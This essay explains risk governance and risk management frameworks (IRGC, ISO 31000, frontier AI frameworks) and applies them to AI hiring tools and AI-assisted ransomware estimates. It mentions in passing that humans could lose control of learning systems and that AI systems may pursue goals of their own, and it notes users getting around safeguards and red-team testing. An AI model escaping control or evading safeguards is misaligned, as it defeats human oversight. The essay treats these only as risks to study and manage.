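# Risk governance applied to artificial intelligence: its tasks, its gaps in accountability and oversight, and a research agenda

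## What risk governance is and the tasks it consists of

Risk governance is the way a society identifies, assesses, judges, manages and communicates risks when many actors share authority over them and disagree about what matters. The term also covers the study of how societies do this and how they could do it better. The field grew out of work on hazards such as air pollution, nuclear power and food safety, and researchers and public bodies now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where authority is at least as widely shared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, lists groups that could help manage the risks of general-purpose AI (models usable for many tasks): engineers, auditors, executives, end users, affected communities, suppliers, governments, standards organisations and civil society.

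The main general framework comes from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss non-profit body that worked from 2003 to 2023. *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025), written by its former scientific chair, its former director and six others, recounts its history. At the start of the century, a small group of corporate, government and academic leaders met informally in Switzerland and concluded that nobody could simply "manage" or "control" many emerging risks. They used the word "governance" for the broader approach these risks needed. Ortwin Renn of the University of Stuttgart led the team that turned this idea into a framework, which IRGC published in 2005.

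*White Paper on Risk Governance* (Renn, 2008), a reprint, starts from risks that no country can handle alone. Air pollution starts in one country and harms people in another. Carbon emissions from many countries change the climate for all of them. Airline accidents happen in similar form everywhere, so countries may do better with a common response. In such cases, often no single authority can make a binding decision, and governments, companies, scientists and civil society have to coordinate.

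Risks also cross sectors. The revised *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework* (IRGC, 2017) contrasts conventional risks, where analysts know the probabilities and the range of harm is limited, with systemic risks, where a whole connected system could break down. Some disputes about risk are also about values, and more data may not settle them. For example, European companies produced evidence to support genetically modified crops, but much of the public distrusted it because the companies had produced it. In 2015 the EU let its member states restrict or ban crops that its own food safety authority had authorised.

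### Risk, governance and management

IRGC defines risk as a combination of how uncertain the consequences of an activity or event are and how severe they would be for "something that humans value". Besides how likely a consequence is, the uncertainty can concern what kind it will be, how severe it will be, and where or when it will happen. A hazard is only the potential for harm, and it may never do any damage if nobody is exposed to it.

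Much of the theory depends on the phrase "something that humans value". Renn points out that people select what to treat as a risk, since risks can't be counted like trees or houses, and that what one person regards as a risk another may regard as fate or as an opportunity. If that is right, somebody has to decide what to assess before assessment can begin, and that decision is partly a choice of values.

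IRGC defines governance as the actions, processes, traditions and institutions through which people exercise authority and make collective decisions. Risk governance includes all the actors, rules, conventions and processes that affect how people collect, analyse and communicate information about a risk and decide what to do about it. IRGC uses the term both to describe how societies make these decisions and to recommend how they should make them, following principles such as transparency, accountability, fairness and respect for the rule of law.

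Risk management is narrower than risk governance. It consists of choosing and carrying out measures to avoid, reduce, transfer or retain a risk, once someone has determined what the risk is, how large it is and whether it is worth taking. Risk governance also includes making those judgments and deciding who makes them. *The Coming of Age of Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2021) traces the theory to a critique of standard risk analysis, in which experts assess a risk and managers then deduce the response from that assessment.

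### The elements of the framework

IRGC divides risk governance into four sequential elements and a group of tasks carried out during all four. Its 2017 text applies the scheme to automated cars, an early case involving AI.

The first task is pre-assessment, which defines what the risk is, who faces it, and the boundaries within which it is considered. It also involves looking for early warnings, existing law and usable methods. For automated cars, this means asking who wants them and for what benefits, who opposes them, and whether current rules allow them. IRGC illustrates the harm of skipping this step with the American subprime mortgage crisis that began in 2007. Critics focused on banks and failed regulation, but IRGC's diagnosis, made with hindsight, is that a proper pre-assessment would also have considered the political pressure to extend home ownership to poorer households and the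 opacity of the financial products.

The second element, appraisal, has two parts. Risk assessment identifies what harm could occur and estimates how likely and how severe it is. Concern assessment, which conventional practice tends to lack, is a systematic study of what affected people believe, value and fear about the risk. For automated cars, risk assessment covers crashes, hacking and privacy. Under concern assessment, IRGC cites surveys in which most people favoured automated cars in general, while some would rather not use one themselves.

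IRGC's best argument for considering both scientific evidence and people's concerns comes from the North Sea herring fishery. Regulators ignored signs that stocks were very low, and the fishery collapsed in 1975. When stocks became dangerously low again in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, and by 2003 the herring had recovered without a closure. IRGC attributes this success to combining stock science with attention to the concerns of fishermen, who took part in the decision. But the regulators had already seen one collapse, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from listening to fishermen.

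The next task is characterisation and evaluation, in which people establish what sort of knowledge there is about the risk and whether it is worth running. Analysts first work out whether the main difficulty is, roughly, that causes are hard to trace (complexity), that evidence is missing (uncertainty), or that people disagree about meaning and values (ambiguity). Decision-makers and stakeholders then judge whether the risk is acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. An acceptable risk needs no reduction, a tolerable risk is worth running if someone reduces it, and an intolerable risk is one that society should avoid whatever the benefit.

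Automated cars show why measurement alone cannot produce this judgement. Morgan and colleagues report that a 2016 IRGC conference considered how safe such cars should be before they may use public roads. Waiting until they pose no risk, as some people demand, prolongs the known dangers of human drivers. The conference report suggested that the best time to allow the cars might be when they are only somewhat safer than human drivers, or arguably even a little earlier, because earlier use brings faster learning and so fewer crashes overall. Engineers can estimate the crash rates, but they cannot determine by measurement whether it is right to expose today's road users to extra risk for the sake of later ones.

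In management, the fourth element, decision-makers generate options, compare them and choose what to do and who will do it. For automated cars, the options include traffic law, vehicle standards, certification and liability rules. Others then carry out the choice, monitor whether it works and report the results so that the original assessment can be revised if needed. IRGC draws the framework as a ring because of this feedback.

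Communication, participation and context are part of every stage. Each stage involves deciding who needs to be informed and heard and who should take part, and considering the institutions and political culture that surround the decision. In many older procedures, communication meant explaining a decision after it was made, but IRGC calls for a two-way exchange from pre-assessment onwards. Context includes a country's regulatory style, public trust in regulators, and whether the responsible bodies have the skills and money to do their part.

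The framework has had some influence on official practice. IRGC says the texts that drew on it include a risk manual of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon and the European Commission's guidance on better regulation. This is good evidence that public bodies found the vocabulary useful, but much weaker evidence that it helped them handle risks better.

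### Why assessors and decision-makers should be different people

IRGC wants one group to be responsible for appraising a risk and another for managing it, on the grounds that this makes both activities more objective and more accountable. Presumably, this is because an assessor who must also pay for the remedy has a motive to find the risk small. Managers who write the assessment themselves can also present their choices as findings, and so avoid being held accountable for them.

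An Italian case shows how the line between scientific assessment and policy decisions can blur under pressure. Six days before an earthquake struck L'Aquila in 2009, members of a national risk commission discussed weeks of minor tremors with local officials, who hoped for reassurance. By IRGC's account, the scientists described the uncertainty of the evidence, but the authorities then told residents to stay calm, presenting their decision to reassure the public as a scientific conclusion that no major earthquake was impending. A court later sentenced the commission members to jail for manslaughter, but a higher court overturned the ruling in 2015.

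The separation is only partial. IRGC has both groups work together on pre-assessment, on characterisation and evaluation, and on the cross-cutting tasks, because framing a risk and judging it both require facts and values. Renn concedes that even the remaining division is unclear in practice. Assessors start from a source of harm and follow its consequences, while managers can intervene at almost any point by changing the want an activity serves, finding a substitute, moving the activity elsewhere or making its potential victims less vulnerable. Managers may also have to act before any assessment exists. Klinke and Renn describe how the field has since moved further from treating assessment, management and communication as distinct.

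The separation is therefore best understood as a rule about who is accountable for which task. Understood this way, it withstands the objection and applies directly to AI, where the company that builds a model has typically both assessed the danger and decided whether to proceed. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, found that no AI developer had explicitly set a level of risk it would not exceed. Developers set one implicitly through the safeguards they chose, and most outsiders could not tell what it was.

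### Governance deficits

When some part of this work is missing or goes wrong, IRGC calls it a governance deficit. Its *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009) distinguishes deficiencies, where an element is lacking, from failures, where people do not act or act without success. It lists 23 common deficits, ten in assessing risks and thirteen in managing them. They include missing an early warning, misrepresenting what is known, and spreading responsibility over several bodies that do not act together. Overreaction is also a deficit, as when a regulator stifles a useful technology.

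The fullest illustration is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", which appeared in British cattle in 1986. Expert groups judged harm to humans "unlikely" but had too little evidence to rule it out. The authorities still told the public repeatedly that British beef was safe, and they kept giving the impression that people could not catch the disease even as evidence mounted that cats and pigs could. Concern for the industry's finances caused a five-week delay in banning animal remains from cattle feed, and enforcement of a second ban, on certain offal in human food, was very lax. BSE had cost the government an estimated £4.4 billion by 2001, and the human form of the disease had killed 165 people by September 2009.

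Several deficits made one another worse here. Nobody was at fault for the poor knowledge at first, but officials then misrepresented what was known, and a public that believed there was no danger had little reason to demand strict enforcement. The Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for both animal health and the interests of farming, a double role that the separation of duties is meant to prevent. But separation also has a drawback. The Department of Health was responsible for public health, and communication between it and the Ministry was slow or non-existent.

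IRGC suggests that organisations use its list of deficits as a checklist for their own arrangements, but there are two reasons for some caution. IRGC itself warns, under the heading of potential surprises, that no one can complete a risk assessment by working through a checklist. Its examples are also mostly cases that ended badly, so they don't show how often the same deficits do no harm, which makes the list better for finding weak spots than for predicting disasters.

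### Three ways of dividing the work

Companies that want a risk process usually start from a different tradition, that of ISO 31000, the general guidelines from the international standards body (ISO, 2018). ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO uses "risk management" to mean all of an organisation's coordinated activities for dealing with risk, including risk assessment. The standard is guidance, and ISO does not allow its use for certification. A revision was at the committee-draft stage in January 2026, according to ISO (2026).

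Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, wrote their framework for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with long experience of dangerous technology. The table compares the two schemes with IRGC's.

| Task | IRGC | ISO 31000 | Campos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling what counts as the risk | Pre-assessment | Scope, context and criteria | No separate step; risk identification starts from the literature on known risks |
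| Estimating harm and likelihood | Appraisal: risk assessment | Risk identification and risk analysis | Risk identification (including models of how harm could come about) and risk analysis |
| Finding out what people value and fear | Appraisal: concern assessment | No separate step; communication and consultation | No separate step; public consultation when a developer sets its own risk tolerance |
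| Judging whether the risk is worth running | Characterisation and evaluation | Risk evaluation, against risk criteria | Risk tolerance, and thresholds that put it into practice |
| Choosing and carrying out measures | Management | Risk treatment | Risk treatment |
| Checking results | Management: monitoring and review | Monitoring and review | Continuous monitoring, under risk treatment |
| Informing and involving others | Cross-cutting: communication and participation | Communication and consultation; recording and reporting | Transparency, under risk governance |
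| Assigning roles | A concern at every stage; separate duties for appraisal and management | Roles, authorities, responsibilities and accountabilities, in the organisational framework | Risk governance |

The three agree closely in the middle rows. They differ at the start, in framing the risk, and in how much weight they give to the views of the people who may be harmed. Campos and colleagues let a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. This rule for scope is demanding, but it leaves the framing to researchers and developers.

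If a model helps a swindler empty someone's bank account, the loss counts under IRGC's definition of risk because the victim valued the money. Under ISO's definition, it counts only to the extent that it affects the objectives of the organisation managing the risk. Those objectives may include avoiding harm to other people, but the definition doesn't require this.

### "Risk governance" in the narrower sense

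"Risk governance" has a different meaning in the last row of the table, though the table does not show this. Campos and colleagues treat it as one of four components of risk management, the one that settles "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done". They are describing arrangements inside a company, where named managers own particular risks, advisers challenge those managers, a board and auditors check them, and there is a duty to report to the outside world. IRGC instead treats risk management as one part of risk governance.

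The narrower usage has become common in AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed risk governance as the last of five stages of risk management, and the 2026 edition lists "governing" as one of four components. Readers who move between the two literatures can easily overestimate what a company is claiming when it says it has "risk governance".

One argument for the narrow sense is that it leads to specific duties for which a named person can be held responsible. IRGC's framework gives little detail on such duties because it has to fit fisheries and power grids as well as firms. Campos and colleagues argue that, in AI, roles and checks deserve their own component because regulation is lacking and risk management practices are young. They are also concerned with harm to society, not just to the company, and want developers to disclose such risks.

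The narrow sense of risk governance mostly leaves out who, beyond the company, has a say. A developer could have a manager for every risk, a chief risk officer and an independent auditor without having consulted any of the people its model might harm. It also could not, on its own, deal with risks that arise from what many developers do together, and IRGC counts failure to deal with such shared problems as a separate deficit. Finally, a company cannot work out from good internal procedure how much risk the rest of society should bear.

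Campos and colleagues largely agree on this last point. They write that, in principle, regulators should set the tolerance for AI risk through democratically legitimate processes, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic failures of aircraft to less than one per billion flight hours. They would have developers set the figure themselves only where there is no regulation, and then in public and after consultation. Setting this tolerance is a central part of risk governance in IRGC's terms, but Campos and colleagues place it under analysis and evaluation. The component they call risk governance begins after the tolerance has been set.

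### First applications to AI

IRGC turned to AI some years before the current general-purpose models appeared. In July 2018, after its work on automated cars, it brought together thirty scientists, developers, policy experts and representatives of industry and insurance near Zurich. IRGC's *The governance of decision-making algorithms* (2018) reports ten main points from the meeting. Several follow directly from the general framework: evaluating the risk separately for each field of use, such as health care or insurance; measuring an algorithm's performance against existing benchmarks; and defining who is accountable and liable. Others concern what was new about the technology, above all that an algorithm could learn and change by itself, and that humans might be unable to take back control.

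*Nine recommendations for the governance of AI systems* (Florin, 2022) also emphasised fields of use. It drew on a 2021 report for an EU research project and addressed mainly the EU. Florin, writing for herself and not for IRGC, argued that policymakers should concentrate on uses rather than on the technology itself, because benefits and risks arise in use. She wanted regulators to treat any automated decision on a critical matter as high-risk if it lacked appropriate human oversight. Even a hospital's appointment scheduler could do harm by failing to recognise an urgent case. She also recommended precaution for some applications, a legitimate process for ruling out others, and a considered balance between public rules and private standards.

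That advice suits a system with one job, such as scoring loan applications. It fits a general-purpose model less well, because the developer cannot list all its uses in advance. Campos and colleagues go further, arguing that developers could lose control of a model while they are still training it, before anyone uses it.

Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl (2022), in *Governance of artificial intelligence*, drew on the literature to sort AI risks and existing guidelines into six matching categories (technological, informational, economic, social, ethical and legal). They then linked the two through a risk management process within a four-layer framework. They intended this conceptual framework as a reference point for public bodies developing their own strategies, and it is useful for seeing which guideline might address which risk.

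IRGC closed in 2023 after struggling to find funds. Morgan and colleagues list its publications, which include work on algorithms and deepfakes but no title on general-purpose models. Meanwhile, AI companies had begun to write their own safety policies. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues compared these policies with established practice and found that they generally neither built on the risk management literature nor referred to it.

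## Framing the risk: what counts as harm from AI, and to whom

Before anyone can estimate a risk from AI, someone has to make at least four choices: whose losses count, which losses count as harm, where the system under study ends, and how far ahead to look. IRGC places these choices in pre-assessment, along with what power the stakeholders have over one another. An organisation that uses the definition of risk in its existing procedures can easily make all four choices without noticing.

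The list of people who could lose something from an AI system is often long. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a standard from the engineering association IEEE that uses self-driving vehicles as an example. Besides users and pedestrians, the standard lists taxi unions, urban planners, parking enforcers and disability advocates. Some of these people will never ride in such a car, and the groups' interests conflict.

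### One hiring tool, framed twice

Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000 with ISO/IEC Guide 51, from which many product safety standards derive. ISO 31000 ties risk to an organisation's own objectives and covers gains as well as losses. Under Guide 51, the size of a risk depends on how likely harm to people is and how bad it would be.

Suppose a hypothetical employer uses an automated tool to screen 2,000 applications for 50 posts, with all figures here invented. About 400 applicants are well qualified, but the tool wrongly rejects 100 of them because of gaps in their employment history, often from caring for children.

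Under ISO 31000, an employer that aims to fill posts quickly and cheaply with capable people faces little risk, because it still has 300 well-qualified candidates for 50 posts. The main remaining risk is a lawsuit. If the employer sees a 1% chance of losing €1 million, the expected loss is €10,000, which may well be less than the value of the recruiters' time the tool saves. The employer could also buy insurance or have the vendor agree to cover any damages.

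Under Guide 51, the focus is on the applicants. Each well-qualified applicant had a one in four chance of being wrongly rejected. If all 400 would otherwise have had an equal chance of a job, the 100 who were rejected would have received 12 or 13 of the jobs between them. Insurance does not help these people. Ziosi and colleagues, who take the safety perspective, do not count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation, because neither reduces harm. To reduce the harm, the employer would have to change the tool or have someone read the rejected applications.

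Even under Guide 51, an analyst who only adds up gains and losses across all applicants might find almost no net harm, because other applicants get the 12 or 13 jobs. To see the problem, the analyst has to look at how the losses fall on particular people or groups. A lost job also may not be the kind of harm Guide 51 covers, since its main concern is human life and physical integrity.

The two analyses would differ much less if the employer made fair treatment of applicants one of its own objectives. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management, counts affected communities and society at large as stakeholders.

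The result also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. An analyst who studies only the model might test how accurately it scores CVs. One who studies the product would also examine the cut-off score and whether recruiters ever look below it. If most large employers in a trade buy the same tool, the same 100 people may fail everywhere and lose access to an occupation, rather than a one in eight chance at one employer. *A New Frame for AI Discourse*, by Johnson and Verdicchio, supports drawing the boundary widely. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) recounts that they count human actors as part of an AI system and warn that debates about AI risk can mistake human autonomy for the machine's. Attributing the hiring cut-off to the model would be such a mistake, because a person chose it.

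The period over which harm is assessed matters for similar reasons. A review of one recruitment round can identify wrongful rejections, but not whether a tool that learns from past hires will become more biased over ten years.

### How researchers define AI risk

There is no agreed definition of AI risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) attributes some of the variation to differences between disciplines. Economists sometimes treat risk as variability under uncertainty, and in finance it may mean uncertainty about returns. Safety engineers combine probability and consequences, and an influential definition by Kaplan and Garrick (1981) has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The paper accordingly defines AI risk as the likelihood of events "caused or exacerbated by AI" combined with the potential severity of their outcomes. The word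 "exacerbated" makes this definition broad, because it includes old problems such as fraud wherever AI makes them worse.

Douglas et al. (2025) define an ethical risk of an AI system as something that may cause stakeholders to fail in their ethical responsibilities to other stakeholders. If employers owe applicants a fair hearing, a hiring tool that may deny them one poses an ethical risk even when nobody can say who would have got the job. This definition covers risks that a count of lost jobs would miss, but people first have to agree on what the responsibilities are.

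Some authors deliberately use "hazard" and "risk" loosely. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI in the workplace, treats the two as synonyms when classifying them, and counts "harms" and "threats" as hazards too. This is reasonable for collecting literature, since a narrower search would miss relevant papers. But it would be a poor basis for an assessment, because it would not distinguish a hazard no worker is exposed to from one that injures people every week.

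*AI Risk*, a systematic review published in *AI and Ethics* in 2026, examines what the term "AI risk" means. It covers 81 English-language texts: 60 journal articles, 18 conference papers, two book chapters and one preprint. Each text had to discuss the concept of risk in relation to AI, at least minimally. The reviewers excluded texts that merely listed risks, because they would have had to guess what "risk" meant in them. Judging by their titles, the 81 texts come from separate debates. Twelve are about the EU's AI Act or its draft, at least eight are about how people perceive AI risks, and another eight are about catastrophic, existential or extreme risks or artificial general intelligence.

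The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, mostly collects the kind of text that this review left out. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) looked for documents that classify AI risks across sectors. Their searches and consultations produced 17,288 unique records. They screened 7,945 of these, using machine learning to decide when further screening was unlikely to find anything, and 43 documents qualified. Expert recommendations up to December 2025 added 31 more, and the researchers extracted 1,725 risk categories and subcategories from the resulting 74 documents.

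Slattery and colleagues follow the Society for Risk Analysis in defining AI risk as "the possibility of an ..." associated with developing or deploying AI. They classify risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. They also classify risks by effect, using seven domains divided into 24 subdomains, from unfair discrimination to AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

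The existing lists were very partial, covering 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range from 1 to 20. Risks from several AI systems interacting appeared in 7% of the documents, and the welfare of AI systems themselves in 3%. The entries attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. The same word could also refer to unrelated problems. For example, "privacy" referred to a model leaking its training data in one document and to freedom from government surveillance in another.

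These percentages show what authors have written about, not how dangerous each risk is. A risk that twenty authors copied from one another counts twenty times. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks, and that nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. They suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. That seems a sensible way to avoid overlooking a risk, but developers can't use the checklist to decide which subdomains deserve most of the effort.

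In a follow-up study, 272 experts rated the 24 subdomains. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they judged that 18 carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trajectories. Framing affects this result too, because a five-year horizon gives more weight to harms that arrive quickly and a single severity scale has to cover very different losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full study, acknowledges some imprecision in using one scale. It leaves AI welfare out of its figures and says the low ratings should not be read as a judgement that the subject is unimportant. IRGC's definition has a related limit, since harm to an AI system would count only if humans valued that system's welfare.

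### Can a violated right be a risk?

The hiring tool might also violate the applicants' right to equal treatment. Researchers disagree about whether risk management can handle this kind of harm. Ziosi and colleagues report that some propose modeling harms such as discrimination and setting thresholds for them, while others see serious conceptual and practical obstacles to expressing such harms as risks.

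The sociology of risk raises a more fundamental objection to the AI Act, which covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. An assessor can't estimate the probability of harm to a right without judging whether a restriction on it is justified, and that judgement is supposed to come after the assessment. When governments regulated nuclear power, experts estimated the chance of an accident and politicians decided whether to accept it. The two steps were never fully separate, but an engineer could describe a meltdown without first ranking society's values. Rights are harder to treat this way because the law permits some restrictions on them, and courts decide whether a restriction goes too far by weighing it against its purpose. Whether a hiring tool that penalises career gaps harms applicants' rights therefore depends partly on whether the employer has a good enough reason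 for the penalty.

On this view, the Act makes political choices when it sorts AI systems by risk, even though the sorting looks technical. Standards bodies then settle the details, but they have no experience with fundamental rights and may end up ranking values where few people will notice. The Act's emphasis on trust is also odd for someone like a job applicant, because the employer decides to use the tool and the applicant is exposed to it whether or not they trust it.

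All risk assessment depends on values, and the general theory already allows for this. Under IRGC's definition, a broken leg and a violated right are both harms because people value what was lost, though people agree more about injuries than about rights. Where they disagree, IRGC calls the risk ambiguous and recommends involving more of the people concerned. Assessors can also separate the factual question from the legal one. For a hiring tool, they can measure how often it rejects qualified applicants with and without career gaps, and leave a court or regulator to decide whether the difference is justified.

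This reply works fairly well for discrimination, where an assessor can count rejections. It is less convincing for dignity or freedom of expression, where it's often unclear what to measure. It also doesn't address the complaint about standards bodies, which concerns who makes the value judgements and whether anyone can see them doing it. Ziosi and colleagues mention one possible remedy, in which panels of different stakeholders inform the thresholds.

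### Systems without a fixed purpose

Product safety usually starts from intended use. The maker states what the product is for, and assessors consider that use and any misuse they can reasonably foresee. For a ladder, the intended use is climbing, and one foreseeable misuse is standing on the top rung.

This is already difficult for AI products with a single stated purpose. *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024) reports interviews with three staff at a medical device company, a vehicle security expert and a policy expert who had worked for the UK's medical device regulator. UK manufacturers must submit a statement of intended use that places a device in a risk class, and the classification relies on precedent. The policy expert said that the rules barely deal with automation, beyond broad ideas such as whether a device informs treatment or drives it.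 The company's data scientist said that there may be nothing to compare a novel AI device with, so the manufacturer has to invent its own way of deciding what accuracy is acceptable. The interviewees had direct experience of these problems, but five people are too few to show how common they are.

The developer of general-purpose AI may have no particular use in mind. Suppose a recruiter pastes a hundred CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten. The chatbot is now a hiring tool, though neither its developer nor the employer's management decided it should be. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a model's capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the systems around it. They find methods for anticipating misuse immature, and say that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically.

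It is also unclear who should do the scoping. A company may both develop a model and sell services based on it, and a customer who trains the model further starts to resemble a developer. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list the components of such a system or to say who is responsible where those components meet. One proposal is an "AI bill of materials", similar to an ingredients list. Without something like it, the developer and the vendor can each assume that the other checked for bias.

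Developers of frontier models partly avoid the problem by asking what a model can do instead of what it is for. This makes sense for help with biological weapons, where the dangerous capability is rare and a developer can test for it. It is much less useful for hiring, because practically every language model can read a CV. The harm in hiring depends on who uses the model and how, so someone closer to the use has to assess it.

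### Signs that the framing has failed

IRGC lists four potential deficits in pre-assessment: missed warnings, wrong scope, conflicting views of the issue, and surprises that nobody had imagined.

A warning helps only if someone can recognise it. The security expert interviewed by Crabtree and colleagues described a car braking system with around 20 sensors that each used machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign off the vehicle said it had no machine learning on it. The story is second-hand, but engineers who believed this would have no reason to look for how learned components fail. Rejected applicants are the people best placed to report that a hiring tool is unfair, but they seldom learn why they were rejected. An employer that has received no complaints and has never checked a sample of rejections therefore knows very little about whether its tool is fair.

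IRGC's example of wrong scope is a risk that seems local but is much broader, or the reverse. In AI, one sign of wrong scope is an assessment that covers a single customer when hundreds use the same model. Another is a list of risks taken from one published source, since a typical list covers little of the field. A narrow scope can still be right. The vendor of a hiring tool, for example, has no need to study biological weapons. But a missing risk is worrying when nobody can explain why it was left out.

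Surprises are harder to detect in advance. According to IRGC, people miss them because they fail to imagine events outside the expected pattern, so a team with this deficit will probably think its list of possible harms is complete.

Disagreement about what the problem is seems healthy at this stage. Framing fails when one group's view sets the scope and the others are left out. In AI, a well-known division is between AI safety, which tends to concentrate on loss of control and catastrophe, and AI ethics, which tends to concentrate on discrimination and other present harms. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which people engage with these tensions: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Disengagement may be the hardest for an outsider to notice, since each side can produce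 a careful assessment that leaves out the other's concerns.

A frame can also be one-sided when nobody disputes it. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, observes that analysts have mostly described harm as either accident or misuse, and argues that some risks, such as AI destabilising nuclear deterrence, fit neither category. The hiring tool could pose a more ordinary risk of this kind. If every large employer in a trade uses it as the vendor intended, and it works as designed, people with career gaps may be unable to find work there.

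## Estimating harm and likelihood

Once people have settled what counts as harm from an AI system, assessors work out how that harm could happen, how severe it would be and how likely it is. They usually identify the source of the risk first, then trace a path from it to the harm, and then estimate who is exposed and how vulnerable they are. They estimate severity and likelihood last, and say how confident they are. In practice they go back and forth between these steps, because a path they notice late may lead them to a source they had missed.

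### Sources, paths and the people exposed

A risk may come from what a model can do, such as write malware, what it tends to do, such as make up facts, or what its surroundings allow it to do, such as send email or run code. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' safety frameworks concentrate on the first two sources and treat the third less systematically. This gap matters because the same model is much more dangerous with access to a company's payment system than without it.

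Engineers have long had techniques for finding sources of risk. In a hazard and operability study, a team takes each parameter of a process and considers what would happen with "no", "more" or "less" of it. This suits a chemical plant, where the team can list the pipes and valves. A neural network has no such parts list, and engineers can't combine the failure rates of its components as they would for a power grid. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) therefore has assessors go through aspects of the system instead: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and what its surroundings let it do.

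Campos and colleagues add open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that no one has identified yet. One of their examples is a model that can read very long inputs. Even if it learned nothing dangerous in training, it might help someone cause harm if they paste the relevant documents into the prompt.

The next step is risk modelling, which means working out stage by stage how a source of risk could lead to a concrete harm. Nuclear engineers use two kinds of diagram for this. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree works forwards from one failure to its possible consequences. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt both to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For cyberattacks, they combined types of attacker, target and method into 560 possible scenarios, then kept those that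 seemed plausible, had precedents or gave AI an important role. They acknowledge that this favours attacks resembling past ones, but think the bias may be justified when looking only 12 months ahead.

*AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2025) estimates who could be hurt using a scheme from disaster planning, which divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In an earthquake zone, the hazard is the earthquake, exposure is the people and buildings there, and vulnerability is how easily the earthquake could harm them. A recommender system on a large platform may be a mild hazard that reaches tens of millions of people, while a care robot may reach very few people, all of them frail.

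Separating these components helps because each can be reduced in a different way. For instance, good backups make the victim of a cyberattack less vulnerable, however capable the attacker's model is. But Zanotti and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate the components well for general-purpose systems, because the uses of these systems are so open-ended that it is unclear who will be exposed.

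### A worked estimate

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on companies in some country, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each successful attack costs $5 million. The expected loss is 1,000 × 2% × $5 million, or $100 million a year.

The 2% could come from a path with four steps. Attackers get into the network in 20% of attempts. Once inside, they reach important systems half the time, and in 40% of those cases they encrypt the data before anyone stops them. The victim's backups then fail half the time. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 2%.

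Now a new AI model helps attackers write more convincing phishing emails, and they get in 30% of the time instead of 20%. The overall success rate rises to 3%, adding ten successful attacks and $50 million in expected loss. If the developer's safeguards stop 80% of the added harm, the model's residual risk is $10 million, on top of the existing $100 million.

The table sets out where each input would come from.

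| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | Partly measured, from police and security firms' records, which are incomplete |
| Success rate without the model | 2% | Partly measured, from past incidents, with judgement about unrecorded failures |
| Loss per successful attack | $5 million | Partly measured, from insurance claims and company reports |
| Rise in the success rate | 1 percentage point | Guessed by experts, using test scores |
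| Share of added harm stopped | 80% | Mostly guessed; testers can measure how many known tricks the safeguards block, but not how attackers will adapt |

The rise in the success rate is the least certain input. If it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percentage points, the added loss is between $5 million and $250 million, of which between $1 million and $50 million remains after safeguards. Uncertainty about the safeguards matters much less. If the rise is one point and the safeguards stop between 60% and 90% of the added harm, between $5 million and $20 million remains. A developer that can fund one more study should therefore measure how much the model helps attackers.

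Two simplifications probably make the estimate too low. The first keeps the number of attempts at 1,000, although easier attacks may attract more attackers. With 1,500 attempts and a 3% success rate, the added loss would be $125 million instead of $50 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar simplification in their method.

The second is that $5 million is a reliable average. Suppose that one successful attack in 500 costs $2 billion and the rest cost about $1 million each. The average is still about $5 million, but at 30 successes a year, a $2 billion loss would occur about once every 17 years. Someone using ten years of records could easily miss it and estimate the average at about $1 million. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when rare losses are this large, and they would model those losses separately.

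### Indicators for risk and for safeguards

Assessors cannot observe in advance how much a new model will help attackers, so they measure a proxy, which Campos and colleagues call a key risk indicator. This is usually the model's score on a capability test, but it can also come from outside the company, such as growing use of language models by criminals. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the number of conversations each month in which users get around them.

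Campos and colleagues link risk indicators to safeguards with an if-then rule. The risk tolerance and the level of the risk indicator together determine the minimum level the safeguards must reach. In their fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%.

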